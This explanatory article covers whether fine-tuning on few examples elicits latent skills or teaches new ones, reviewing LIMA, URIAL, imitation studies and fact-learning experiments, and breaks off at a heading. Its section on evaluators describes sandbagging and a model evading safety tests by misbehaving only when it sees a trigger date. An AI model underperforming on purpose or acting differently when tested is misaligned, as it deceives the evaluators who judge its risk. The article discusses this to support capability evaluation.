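# Small-sample fine-tuning: does it bring out a skill the model had, or teach a new one?

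## What elicitation and teaching mean, and why the difference matters

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a general language model, a program that predicts text, into a chat assistant, a coding tool or a math problem solver. Sometimes a handful of examples is enough for a model to succeed at a task it used to fail. The model may already have had the skill from its first and much larger round of training, so that the examples only brought it out, which researchers call elicitation. Or the examples may have given the model a skill it lacked, which is teaching. Researchers disagree about how much of fine-tuning is elicitation. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view, nearly all of a model's knowledge and skill comes from the first round, and later training mainly selects a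 style or format.

Suppose two models both score 2% on a chemistry test, and a developer fine-tunes each until it scores 80%. The first takes ten worked examples to get there and the second takes a hundred thousand. Test scores alone would not distinguish the two models, but it is natural to suspect that the first could nearly do chemistry before training, while the second learned much of it from the examples. It is harder to say exactly what this suspicion means and how to check it.

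### How a language model learns

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which might become "un", "believe" and "able". Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Most of these parameters are called weights.

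The first round of training is pretraining, in which a developer trains the model on an enormous and varied body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit when p is one half, 3 bits when p is one eighth, and close to zero when p is close to 1. Each training step shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on one batch of text. One full pass through the training examples is an epoch, and fine-tuning often runs for several. Because a model can memorise its training examples, developers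 keep some examples back and compute the loss on those too, which is called the test loss. If the training loss falls and the test loss does not, the model has memorised its examples without gaining anything that carries over to new ones.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a chosen set of questions and answers. It can adjust every weight in the model, but some methods need fewer computing resources. The best known is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might learn two thin grids of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which have 65,536 trainable numbers in total, and add their product to the original.

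The examples can also come from another model, usually a stronger one, in which case the training is called distillation. Reinforcement learning uses no example answers. Instead, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

### Two definitions

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes elicitation from teaching by what the model's weights already contain. Fine-tuning elicits a skill when it brings out structure that was already in the model but hard to access. It teaches a skill when it adds predictive structure the model lacked, meaning regularities that help predict the right answers. The paper's main contribution is a way to measure, in bits, how much predictive structure a model absorbs in training.

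Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on outputs instead. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and further optimisation. They call training elicitation if it only changes how often those behaviours occur, and capability creation, their term for teaching, if it brings new behaviours within reach. The word "practically" is necessary because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of tokens. Without it, every model would count as able to write out every correct proof, and no training could ever teach it one.

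Li and Liu grade behaviours within and around the accessible support by how easily the model can reach them. Some lie in "basins", where the model produces them reliably under ordinary sampling. Others lie in "tails", where a single attempt will usually miss them but many samples will turn them up. Others sit behind "barriers", because the model must get through a series of individually unlikely steps to reach them, as in a long proof or a task with many tool calls. Finally, the base model gives some behaviours no probability at all, so neither imitation nor reward has anything to amplify unless new information comes from outside.

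The tails are where a large gain in score is easiest to mistake for a new skill, and a little arithmetic shows why. Many reinforcement-learning methods maximise reward while penalising the model for drifting from the base model. Li and Liu derive the ideal result of such training. If p₀(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y, R(y) is the reward for that answer and β sets the strength of the penalty, the new probability is

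q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a base model that answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts. Let a correct answer earn a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and set β to 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The success rate goes from 0.1% to about 96%. On a benchmark (a standard test) this would look like a skill that had appeared from nowhere, and yet anyone who had drawn a thousand samples from the base model would have had a 63% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Had the base model's success rate been one in a trillion, the same formula would lift it only to about one in 45 million, and in practice the training run would never come across a correct answer to reward.

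The size of an improvement is therefore poor evidence of teaching, and so is the name of the training method. Li and Liu argue that it is too coarse to treat supervised fine-tuning as mere imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery, as discussions of the subject often do. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can give a weaker model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its base version may only amplify behaviour it already had.

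The two definitions usually agree, but not always. A model might have all the knowledge that a long proof requires and still have no realistic chance of putting it together. The definition that Donoway and colleagues use points towards elicitation in this case, because most of the structure is already present, while Li and Liu's points towards creation, because the model can't realistically produce the proof. Li and Liu's definition also makes the answer depend on how many samples are drawn, since a skill within reach of a laboratory that draws a million may be out of reach for a user who draws one. They accept this, and they present accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single correct way to measure it. This seems reasonable, because the claim that a model already had a skill is hard to test until someone specifies how much effort would have counted as finding it.

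### Three states, two of which look alike

For any task, a model can be in one of three states. It may have the skill and show it when simply asked, in which case fine-tuning can only refine its performance. It may have the skill in some usable form but not show it, so the skill is latent. Or it may lack the skill.

A skill can stay latent for several reasons. One is that a base model continues text, and a question has many reasonable continuations. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", where "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct, depending on the task. A model that can add may score badly because it gives the wrong kind of response, and one example may be enough to fix that. Other reasons have to do with earlier training. Josh Clymer lists some of them in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post for the AI safety research organisation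 Redwood Research. A model may have picked up an aversion to harmful tasks that persists even after training meant to make it purely helpful. It may imitate what a person would write when a better strategy is available. Or it may be sandbagging, strategically underperforming to appear safer than it is.

Each of these produces a low score, as does real inability, so a score measured under one set of conditions before training cannot distinguish a latent skill from an absent one. If a better prompt or a thousand samples produces correct answers, the skill was there, but a failure cannot show that it is missing, because the next prompt might work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers tried to elicit the capability is only a claim about a testing configuration. The audit cites work by METR,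 an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the elicitation method made a much larger difference on certain tasks than the model version did.

We also can't tell elicitation from teaching by the score after training, as the two chemistry models show. The remaining evidence is how much training each model needed.

### What evaluators need to know

Developers and governments test models for dangerous skills, often before release, and act on the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Testing matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, developers cannot recall them, and users can fine-tune them privately.

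Suppose the chemistry test concerns weapons. Both models fail it, so a careless evaluator would judge both safe. But anyone who can write ten good examples and rent a little computing power can get the skill from the first model, so an assessment of the original model should count the skill as present. To get it from the second, the same person must first collect a hundred thousand correct examples, which in a secretive field may be harder than the training itself. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to access a latent capability, while a capability that has to be taught is behind a higher and more predictable information barrier. They add that the difference matters for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) even when the computation spent and the final performance are equal. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper on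 the same measure, explains for lay readers that a model that "knows" how to do something dangerous but has not been given the right prompt carries a very different risk from one that lacks the capability.

This is also why evaluators want to know a model's best performance as well as its average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that what is possible today only under favourable conditions may soon be widespread, and that advance notice gives institutions time to prepare.

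Clymer defines elicitation as finding an upper limit on how well a model could do at a task and similar ones once it is in use. It is the third of four steps in a capability evaluation. The developer first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into company code each month. The developer then builds a test task that resembles the dangerous one, pushes the model to its best performance on that task, and extrapolates from the result to the original risk.

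This definition leaves out whether the model already had the skill. How much that matters depends on which of two threats the ceiling is for. One is a person who modifies or prompts the model to do harm, and here Clymer has a team of testers stand in for the attacker. Prior skill then matters only because it affects the resources the attacker needs. If a realistic attacker had the resources to train on a hundred thousand examples, the assessment should include what those examples would teach. The other threat is that the model itself behaves worse in use than it did under test, because something in its new surroundings unlocks the behaviour. No attacker is retraining the model in that case, so a skill that the evaluators trained into it is weak evidence about the model they started with.

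The second threat complicates one of evaluators' main tools, which is to fine-tune the model on some of a set of dangerous tasks and test it on the rest. Clymer's example is a task in which the model must evade safety testing by misbehaving only when it sees the date 2024. Fine-tuning on that task directly would probably produce the behaviour even in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so success would show only that the behaviour is easy to learn. Evaluators can make the training tasks less like the test tasks, to bring out a skill without teaching it, but a sandbagging model might then perform to its full ability on the training tasks and still underperform on the test tasks.

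Fine-tuning can also lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. The Redwood Research post points out that human demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few to bring out a skill, and that a model may do worse by copying people than by using its own strategies. A failed attempt at elicitation is therefore weaker evidence of a missing skill than it looks, and evaluators who report one should say how much training they used.

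Counting examples is the obvious but crude way to measure the amount of training, since ten one-line answers and ten solutions of several pages are very different amounts. Researchers have also proposed measuring the bits of information the model absorbs, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help, and the computation that fine-tuning uses as a share of pretraining.

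## A chat assistant from a thousand examples: LIMA

The argument about elicitation began with counting examples, though this is a crude measure. In early 2023 developers turned base models into chat assistants by training them on instruction sets of up to several million examples, then using reinforcement learning from the judgements of human raters. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 examples and no reinforcement learning, and people often liked the resulting assistant's answers as much as those of commercial products. The name is short for "Less Is More for Alignment", where alignment means training a base model to respond as a helpful and harmless assistant, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning in AI safety.

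### The thousand examples

The base model was LLaMA 65B, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta. The researchers took 400 questions, with their answers, from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Half were on science and technology and half on subjects such as cooking and travel. Another 200 examples were wikiHow articles, with the title ("How to cook an omelette?") as the question and the article as the answer. A Reddit forum for short fiction supplied 150 more, and a public collection of language tasks supplied 50. The researchers wrote the last 200 themselves. The whole set came to about 750,000 tokens.

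Zhou and colleagues wanted varied questions with answers in a consistent style. From Stack Exchange they kept only top answers with a score of at least 10, and they dropped any that were very short or very long, used "I" or "my", or mentioned other answers. When they wrote answers themselves, they kept a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request.

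Training ran for 15 epochs in batches of 32, which is fewer than 500 steps. As it went on, the model got worse at predicting 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples, normally a sign of memorisation, while ChatGPT gave the model's answers higher and higher grades. Because the test loss was a poor guide to answer quality, the researchers chose a version by hand from between the 5th and 10th epochs, using 50 prompts they had set aside. This pattern fits the idea that the model was learning a manner of answering, since a model learning more about the subjects would be expected to get better at predicting what knowledgeable people write about them.

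### What people preferred

The test had 300 new prompts, 230 from a second group of the paper's authors and 70 from Reddit. The two groups of authors had been in contact beforehand, so the test prompts were probably more like the training prompts than a stranger's would have been. Crowd workers saw each prompt with two answers, one from LIMA and one from another system, and chose the better answer or said that neither was better.

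LIMA's answer won or tied 65% of the time against OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These were the versions of April 2023, all long since surpassed. The most informative comparison was with Alpaca 65B, which the researchers made by fine-tuning the same base model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers, even though Alpaca had 52 times as many fine-tuning examples.

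Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, judging 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, such as a request for a stand-up routine, they judged 9 answers excellent and 4 failures. LIMA was less reliable on safety, responding safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

To test which features of the data mattered, the team trained a smaller 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each set, the model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than the one trained on unfiltered answers. Training on Stack Exchange, which has varied questions, also led to higher scores than training on wikiHow, where every question is a "how to". Adding more Stack Exchange examples, up to 16 times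 the original number, made no difference. This last result applies only to adding more data of the same kind, since all the examples came from Stack Exchange.

It is less clear what "quality" meant. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000. With GPT-4 as judge, this model beat Llama 2 7B trained on LIMA's hand-picked set in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%, even though an automatic grader had given most of the long answers only middling scores. Careful selection may therefore matter less than Zhou and colleagues thought, but the finding adds to the evidence that 1,000 examples are enough for this kind of test.

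Small additions to the training data had large effects. The original 1,000 examples were all single-turn, and in 6 of 10 live chats LIMA failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. In another trial, they added six examples with a prescribed structure, such as a product page with set headings. The model could then write a marketing plan to a given outline, although no example contained one.

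These trials are small, but they are the paper's best evidence of elicitation. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, and the version trained without them already gave excellent replies almost half the time.

### What the hypothesis claims

Zhou and colleagues presented their results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which they stated in the same paper. It holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They therefore predicted that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to achieve it.

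The experiment tested that prediction only for chat. It measured how often people preferred one answer to another, without checking answers against a key. The hypothesis covers all of a model's knowledge and skill, including mathematics and programming. LIMA's results would look the same if a model needed 1,000 examples to become good at conversation but a hundred thousand to become good at programming.

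The hypothesis implies that a few examples will be enough, but finding that they are enough doesn't prove the hypothesis, because there could be other explanations. For instance, the judges might reward style, which is quick to learn. Later work has therefore tried to look more directly at what tuning changes, and to use tests that have right answers.

### Prompting instead of training

If tuning only selects a style, a prompt should be able to select it too. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this with URIAL, a method that doesn't change the model's weights. URIAL puts the same 1,011-token text before every question. The text describes how the assistant should behave, then gives three sample questions with polished answers.

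The researchers tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary ones for qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety, all on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were:

| Base model | Simple prompt, no examples | URIAL, three examples | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
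| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

About a page and a half of text did slightly better than the developer's own fine-tuning for two of the three models. For comparison, GPT-4 scored about 4.8.

Lin and colleagues also compared base and tuned models token by token. They had the tuned model write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and noted where the tuned model's choice ranked among the base model's predictions. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the tuned model's choice ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen most of the tokens in the word "Chihuahua"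 and in the animal's weight and length. The models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

This is more direct evidence than LIMA's, but the percentages overstate how well the base model would do alone. At every position it continues text that the tuned model began, so it never has to start a good answer itself. The count also gives every token equal weight, although one wrong digit can spoil a calculation. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

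*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) offers similar support. When prompted with sample answers and rough hints about content, base models gave responses that resembled tuned models' responses as closely as the tuned models' responses resembled each other. The hints weaken this evidence somewhat, because they supply part of what the base model would otherwise have had to come up with.

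A broader test was less favourable to prompting. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who also ran the longest-answers experiment, compared nine base models prompted with URIAL against their official tuned versions. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. URIAL had the lower average for all nine models. It scored higher on the first turn for two, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their original tests, but it usually did much worse on the second turn. With URIAL, the GPT-4 base model averaged 6.50 overall and 5.04 on the second turn, compared with 8.99 and 9.03 for the tuned version. Part of the reason is that URIAL's examples all have a single turn. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B two-turn examples, its second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, well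 below the tuned version's 7.73.

One of their other results favours elicitation, because it shows that much of what looked like an inability to follow instructions came from unlucky sampling. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. With the temperature at zero and a penalty on repetition, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the tuned version.

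The other result comes from altering the examples. In this comparison, the same model scored 6.52 with no examples and 6.99 with the complete question-and-answer pairs. Showing it the three sample answers without their questions raised the score almost as much, to 6.94. Matching the answers to the wrong questions lowered it to 5.04. Most of the improvement seems to have come from showing the model what a good answer looks like, rather than which questions call for which answers.

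### Style without ability

High ratings might hide a lack of ability if judges reward style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed that this happens in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on large collections of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's outputs as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

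The paper also reports results on tests with right answers. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, LLaMA 7B scored 17 before the training and 10 after, and the 13B model went from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. Accuracy also did not improve on the other benchmarks, which covered general knowledge and programming.

The imitators had improved at resembling ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitator's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but was wrong throughout.

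This weakens the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis more than the hypothesis itself. Gudibande and colleagues agree that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and describe fine-tuning as a light way to train a model to extract its own knowledge. Their imitation models largely fit the hypothesis, since they acquired a style and no new knowledge. But if raters can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one, LIMA's preference scores are weak evidence of what LIMA knew.

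Narrower training did raise the factual scores. After training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs written by ChatGPT in the style of Natural Questions, the 7B model scored 22 and the 13B model 27. The scores alone don't show whether the pairs taught the models new facts or brought out facts they already knew by showing them how to give the short answers that the test rewards.

### Scores that keep rising

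Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, made the case against the hypothesis with tests of this objective kind. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or so examples of a single task. The tasks were school mathematics, programming, following detailed instructions, and "multihop" questions, which require two facts in sequence. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, roughly along a power law:

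P = a · D^(1/b),

where P is accuracy in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted for each model and task.

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve gives 35.5% accuracy at 100 examples, 48.0% at 1,000 and 62.4% at 7,500, the whole training set. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. A developer who stopped at 1,000 examples, as LIMA did, would therefore score about 14 points lower than with the whole set. A larger b means a flatter curve. For the same model on programming, b is 23.43, so ten times the data improves the score by only about a tenth.

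The formula describes the measured range but can't hold far beyond it, because the mathematics curve would pass 100% accuracy at around 280,000 examples. It also gives zero accuracy for zero examples, so it can't be used to estimate what the base model could do.

Raghavendra and colleagues then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, which fits the hypothesis. But reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

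They also repeated LIMA's recipe on Llama 3 8B and compared the result with the same model trained on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging the same answers with LIMA's comparison prompt, preferred the LIMA version's answer in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics version's in 0.24%. This is probably the most damaging single result for LIMA's evaluation method, although on multihop questions the judge did prefer the more accurate model.

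The rising curves refute the idea that a handful of examples brings a model to its best on every task, but they don't show that the later examples taught anything new. More practice might make a model reliably use a method it had used only occasionally, which Li and Liu would count as elicitation. To tell the difference, the researchers would have had to sample many answers from the base model and check how often they were right. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for elicitation when they write that the models improved their reasoning or learned to apply it effectively. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) reply to the objection that the hypothesis has no definite meaning until someone specifies a target level of performance.

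A last experiment tested knowledge that pretraining could not have supplied. The team collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote two questions about each. One was about the fact itself, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other was a multihop question, which needed a further step, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version they had first trained on older multihop questions.

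After fine-tuning on the new events, the base model answered 65% of the direct questions and 37% of the two-step ones. The version with reasoning practice answered 81% and 55%. The direct questions were in the training data, so only the two-step questions tested whether the models could use what they had learned. Before training on the news, the practised model already answered 27% of the two-step questions, compared with 12% for the base model, and the training then raised both scores by about the same amount. The practice made a clearer difference when the relevant event was included in the prompt, with the practised model scoring 71% and the base model 34%.

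Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, though slowly, and training on old material can make a model better at using new material. Both findings are consistent with the claim that *almost* all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, because a hundred news events are a tiny addition. But they contradict the stronger reading that later training can only choose a format.

### How much of the change is in the last step

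In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the gain from tuning is style. A language model processes its input through many layers, and a final layer turns the result into a score for each possible next token. The researchers froze everything except that final layer and trained a correction to it that brought the base model's token probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. They call what the correction captures superficial, because it can change which words the model picks but not how the model relates one part of the text to another.

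The correction gave Llama 2 all of the gains from full tuning on tests of toxic and harmful output. Before tuning, the 7B model gave seriously harmful answers to 66% of harmful requests, and with the correction it gave none. On GSM8K, the correction raised the 7B model's score from 3.7% to 14.0% and the 13B model's from 6.6% to 22.6%, while the fully tuned versions scored 23.0% and 32.4%. Chen and colleagues report that the correction produced, on average, 58% of the gain from full tuning in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness.

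One of their examples shows what the correction missed. Asked for the cost of some pastries, base Llama 2 added up three prices and ignored the quantities. With the correction, it worked step by step and found the right subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The tuned model gave the correct total, $694. At the first digit of the total, the base model favoured an 8 and the tuned model a 6. Lin and colleagues' method would count this as one changed token in a long answer.

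The 58% figure does not hold in every case. The same calculation for mathematics gives about 25% for Mistral 7B and 38% for the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen. The line between superficial and deep also depends partly on definition. The correction was trained on the tuned model's outputs for about 1,000 mathematics questions, and a step-by-step layout is a style that helps a model get the right answer. The two sides disagree largely about whether to call that format or skill.

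Chen and colleagues ran the same tests on LIMA's data. Training on it raised Llama 2 7B's GSM8K score only from 3.7% to 5.8%, and lowered Mistral 7B's from 22.4% to 1.4%. It also made the Llama model more harmful, with serious failures on 84% of harmful requests. URIAL's prompt, which explicitly calls for safe answers, cut that figure to 7%. A thousand good chat examples do not bring out everything a model can do, and they can suppress some of it.

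### Elicitation without "superficial"

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, accepts much of the idea behind LIMA but rejects the idea's name. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay for the newsletter Interconnects, he argues that post-training (everything after the main part of pretraining) extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the base model. He compares it to a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving aerodynamics and other systems, and can gain more from that work than from changing the chassis. His own team raised the average score of a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining.

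Lambert objects to "superficial" because the changes can go well beyond tone. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. He thinks LIMA got some important intuitions right for the wrong reasons. It showed that a few thousand examples can greatly change a model's performance on chat evaluations, but it left casual readers thinking that more data would not help with harder skills.

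Lambert also answers the view that post-training teaches specific skills. Its supporters can point to OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset on which scores kept improving up to 14.3 million examples. He replies that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems has since achieved much better results. He takes this efficiency as a sign that the model already had the ability.

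Lambert cites Raghavendra and colleagues as showing that post-training can also teach new skills, and he expects that teaching may eventually become the more important part. But he writes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and he thinks it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. That is a sensible rule for someone who builds models and is deciding what to work on. An evaluator can't rely on it, because the evaluator is trying to find out whether the model already had the skill.

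## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

It is easier to check whether a model already had a fact than whether it already had a skill. Before training, an experimenter can ask the model the same question many times and compare its answers with a key. If the model never gets it right, the experimenter can train it on the answer and compare the result with training on an answer it could already give. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues sorted more than 80,000 facts by how well a model knew them, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned them, it also began to hallucinate, giving fluent but false answers to questions it could answer before.

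### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The questions came from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. "Paris", "located in" and "France" become the question "Where is Paris located?" and the answer "France". The researchers used 12 relations, such as birthplaces, spouses and record labels, for training and for the main test. They kept seven more for a second test, and no subject or object appeared in both the training and the test questions.

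The model was the base version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in a Google model family. To get a base model to answer in the right form, the researchers put four solved questions about the same relation before each new one. They did this with ten different random sets of four. For each set they took one "greedy" answer (always the most probable token) and 16 random samples at a temperature of 0.5. Each question therefore got 170 attempts, which determined its category:

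| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda and sometimes answered Belmopan, so the fact is MaybeKnown. The scheme is a practical version of Li and Liu's accessible support, with a limit of 170 attempts. For WeaklyKnown facts, the correct answer has a low probability and appears only with repeated sampling.

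Taking more or fewer samples would move the line between WeaklyKnown and Unknown. If the model gives the right answer in 1% of samples, there is about a one in five chance that 160 samples will all miss it. The grading was also strict. When the researchers checked 100 answers that they had marked wrong, 10 were acceptable paraphrases or were correct at a different level of detail. But the Unknown label seems to be right most of the time, because no fine-tuned model in the main comparison correctly answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions.

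In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) found more exceptions with other models. They fine-tuned Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B on MaybeKnown facts only, then sorted all the facts again. Of the Unknown facts, 3.4% had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown for Qwen2, and 8.3% for Llama 3. Repeating the sort without training suggested that chance explained only part of the movement. Li and colleagues propose that the models inferred some facts from others. The models may also have become better at retrieving facts they had barely stored, which would be elicitation.

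### First the format, then the facts

Each training set had 6,142 questions, and the researchers varied the share of Unknown ones from none to all. They trained all of the model's weights for 50 epochs, by which point it answered every training question correctly. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, which is when a developer using early stopping would end the training.

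At that peak, the model had learned to answer correctly most of the Known training examples (those in the first three categories) but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. It learned the Unknown examples so much more slowly that they had hardly any effect at early stopping. When Gekhman and colleagues trained without them, the test score at that point was almost the same. After 50 epochs, however, the models that had trained on Unknown examples did worse than the models that hadn't, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

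The test scores are informative because the facts are independent of each other. Learning where 6,000 people were born does not help a model work out where someone else was born, so a model that answers a test question correctly almost always learned the answer in pretraining. About a third of the test questions were Unknown, so the highest score a model could realistically reach was about 67%.

The researchers recorded test accuracy after every epoch for every training mixture, and fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

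accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (K/N) − 8.3 · (U/N),

where N is the number of training examples, and K and U are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has fitted so far. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86).

If half the training set is Known and half Unknown, and after a few epochs the model has fitted 90% of the Known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones, then K/N is 0.45 and U/N is 0.05. The predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4, or 39.8%. Once the model has fitted every example, both fractions are 0.5 and the prediction is 36.4%. For this mixture, the researchers measured 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula's predictions are two or three points too low at each stage, but the predicted fall of 3.4 points roughly matches the measured fall of 4.2.

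The most revealing results come from models that trained on a single category:

| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
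| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The model trained only on Unknown facts scored 37.5% at early stopping, only three points less than the model trained on facts it knew perfectly. The first model had memorised few of its training answers by then, but it had learned the form of the task, which is to reply to a short question with a short name. This was enough to answer 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions. This is an unusually clear case of elicitation, because the facts in the examples could not have helped with the test.

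Over the next 40 or so epochs, the same model memorised the answers and its score fell to 25.8%. It missed almost half of the questions that the base model had answered correctly with all ten prompts. So the same 6,142 examples first brought out what the model knew, then taught it new facts and made it worse at recalling old ones. Whether a dataset elicits or teaches therefore depends partly on how long the model trains on it.

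Accuracy also depended on which familiar facts the model was trained on. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave 69.9% accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions, while training on HighlyKnown facts in the same format gave 60.1%. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style or format, which counts against a strict reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The gain still looks like elicitation, since the base model could already produce these answers some of the time.

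### Why learning new facts damages old ones

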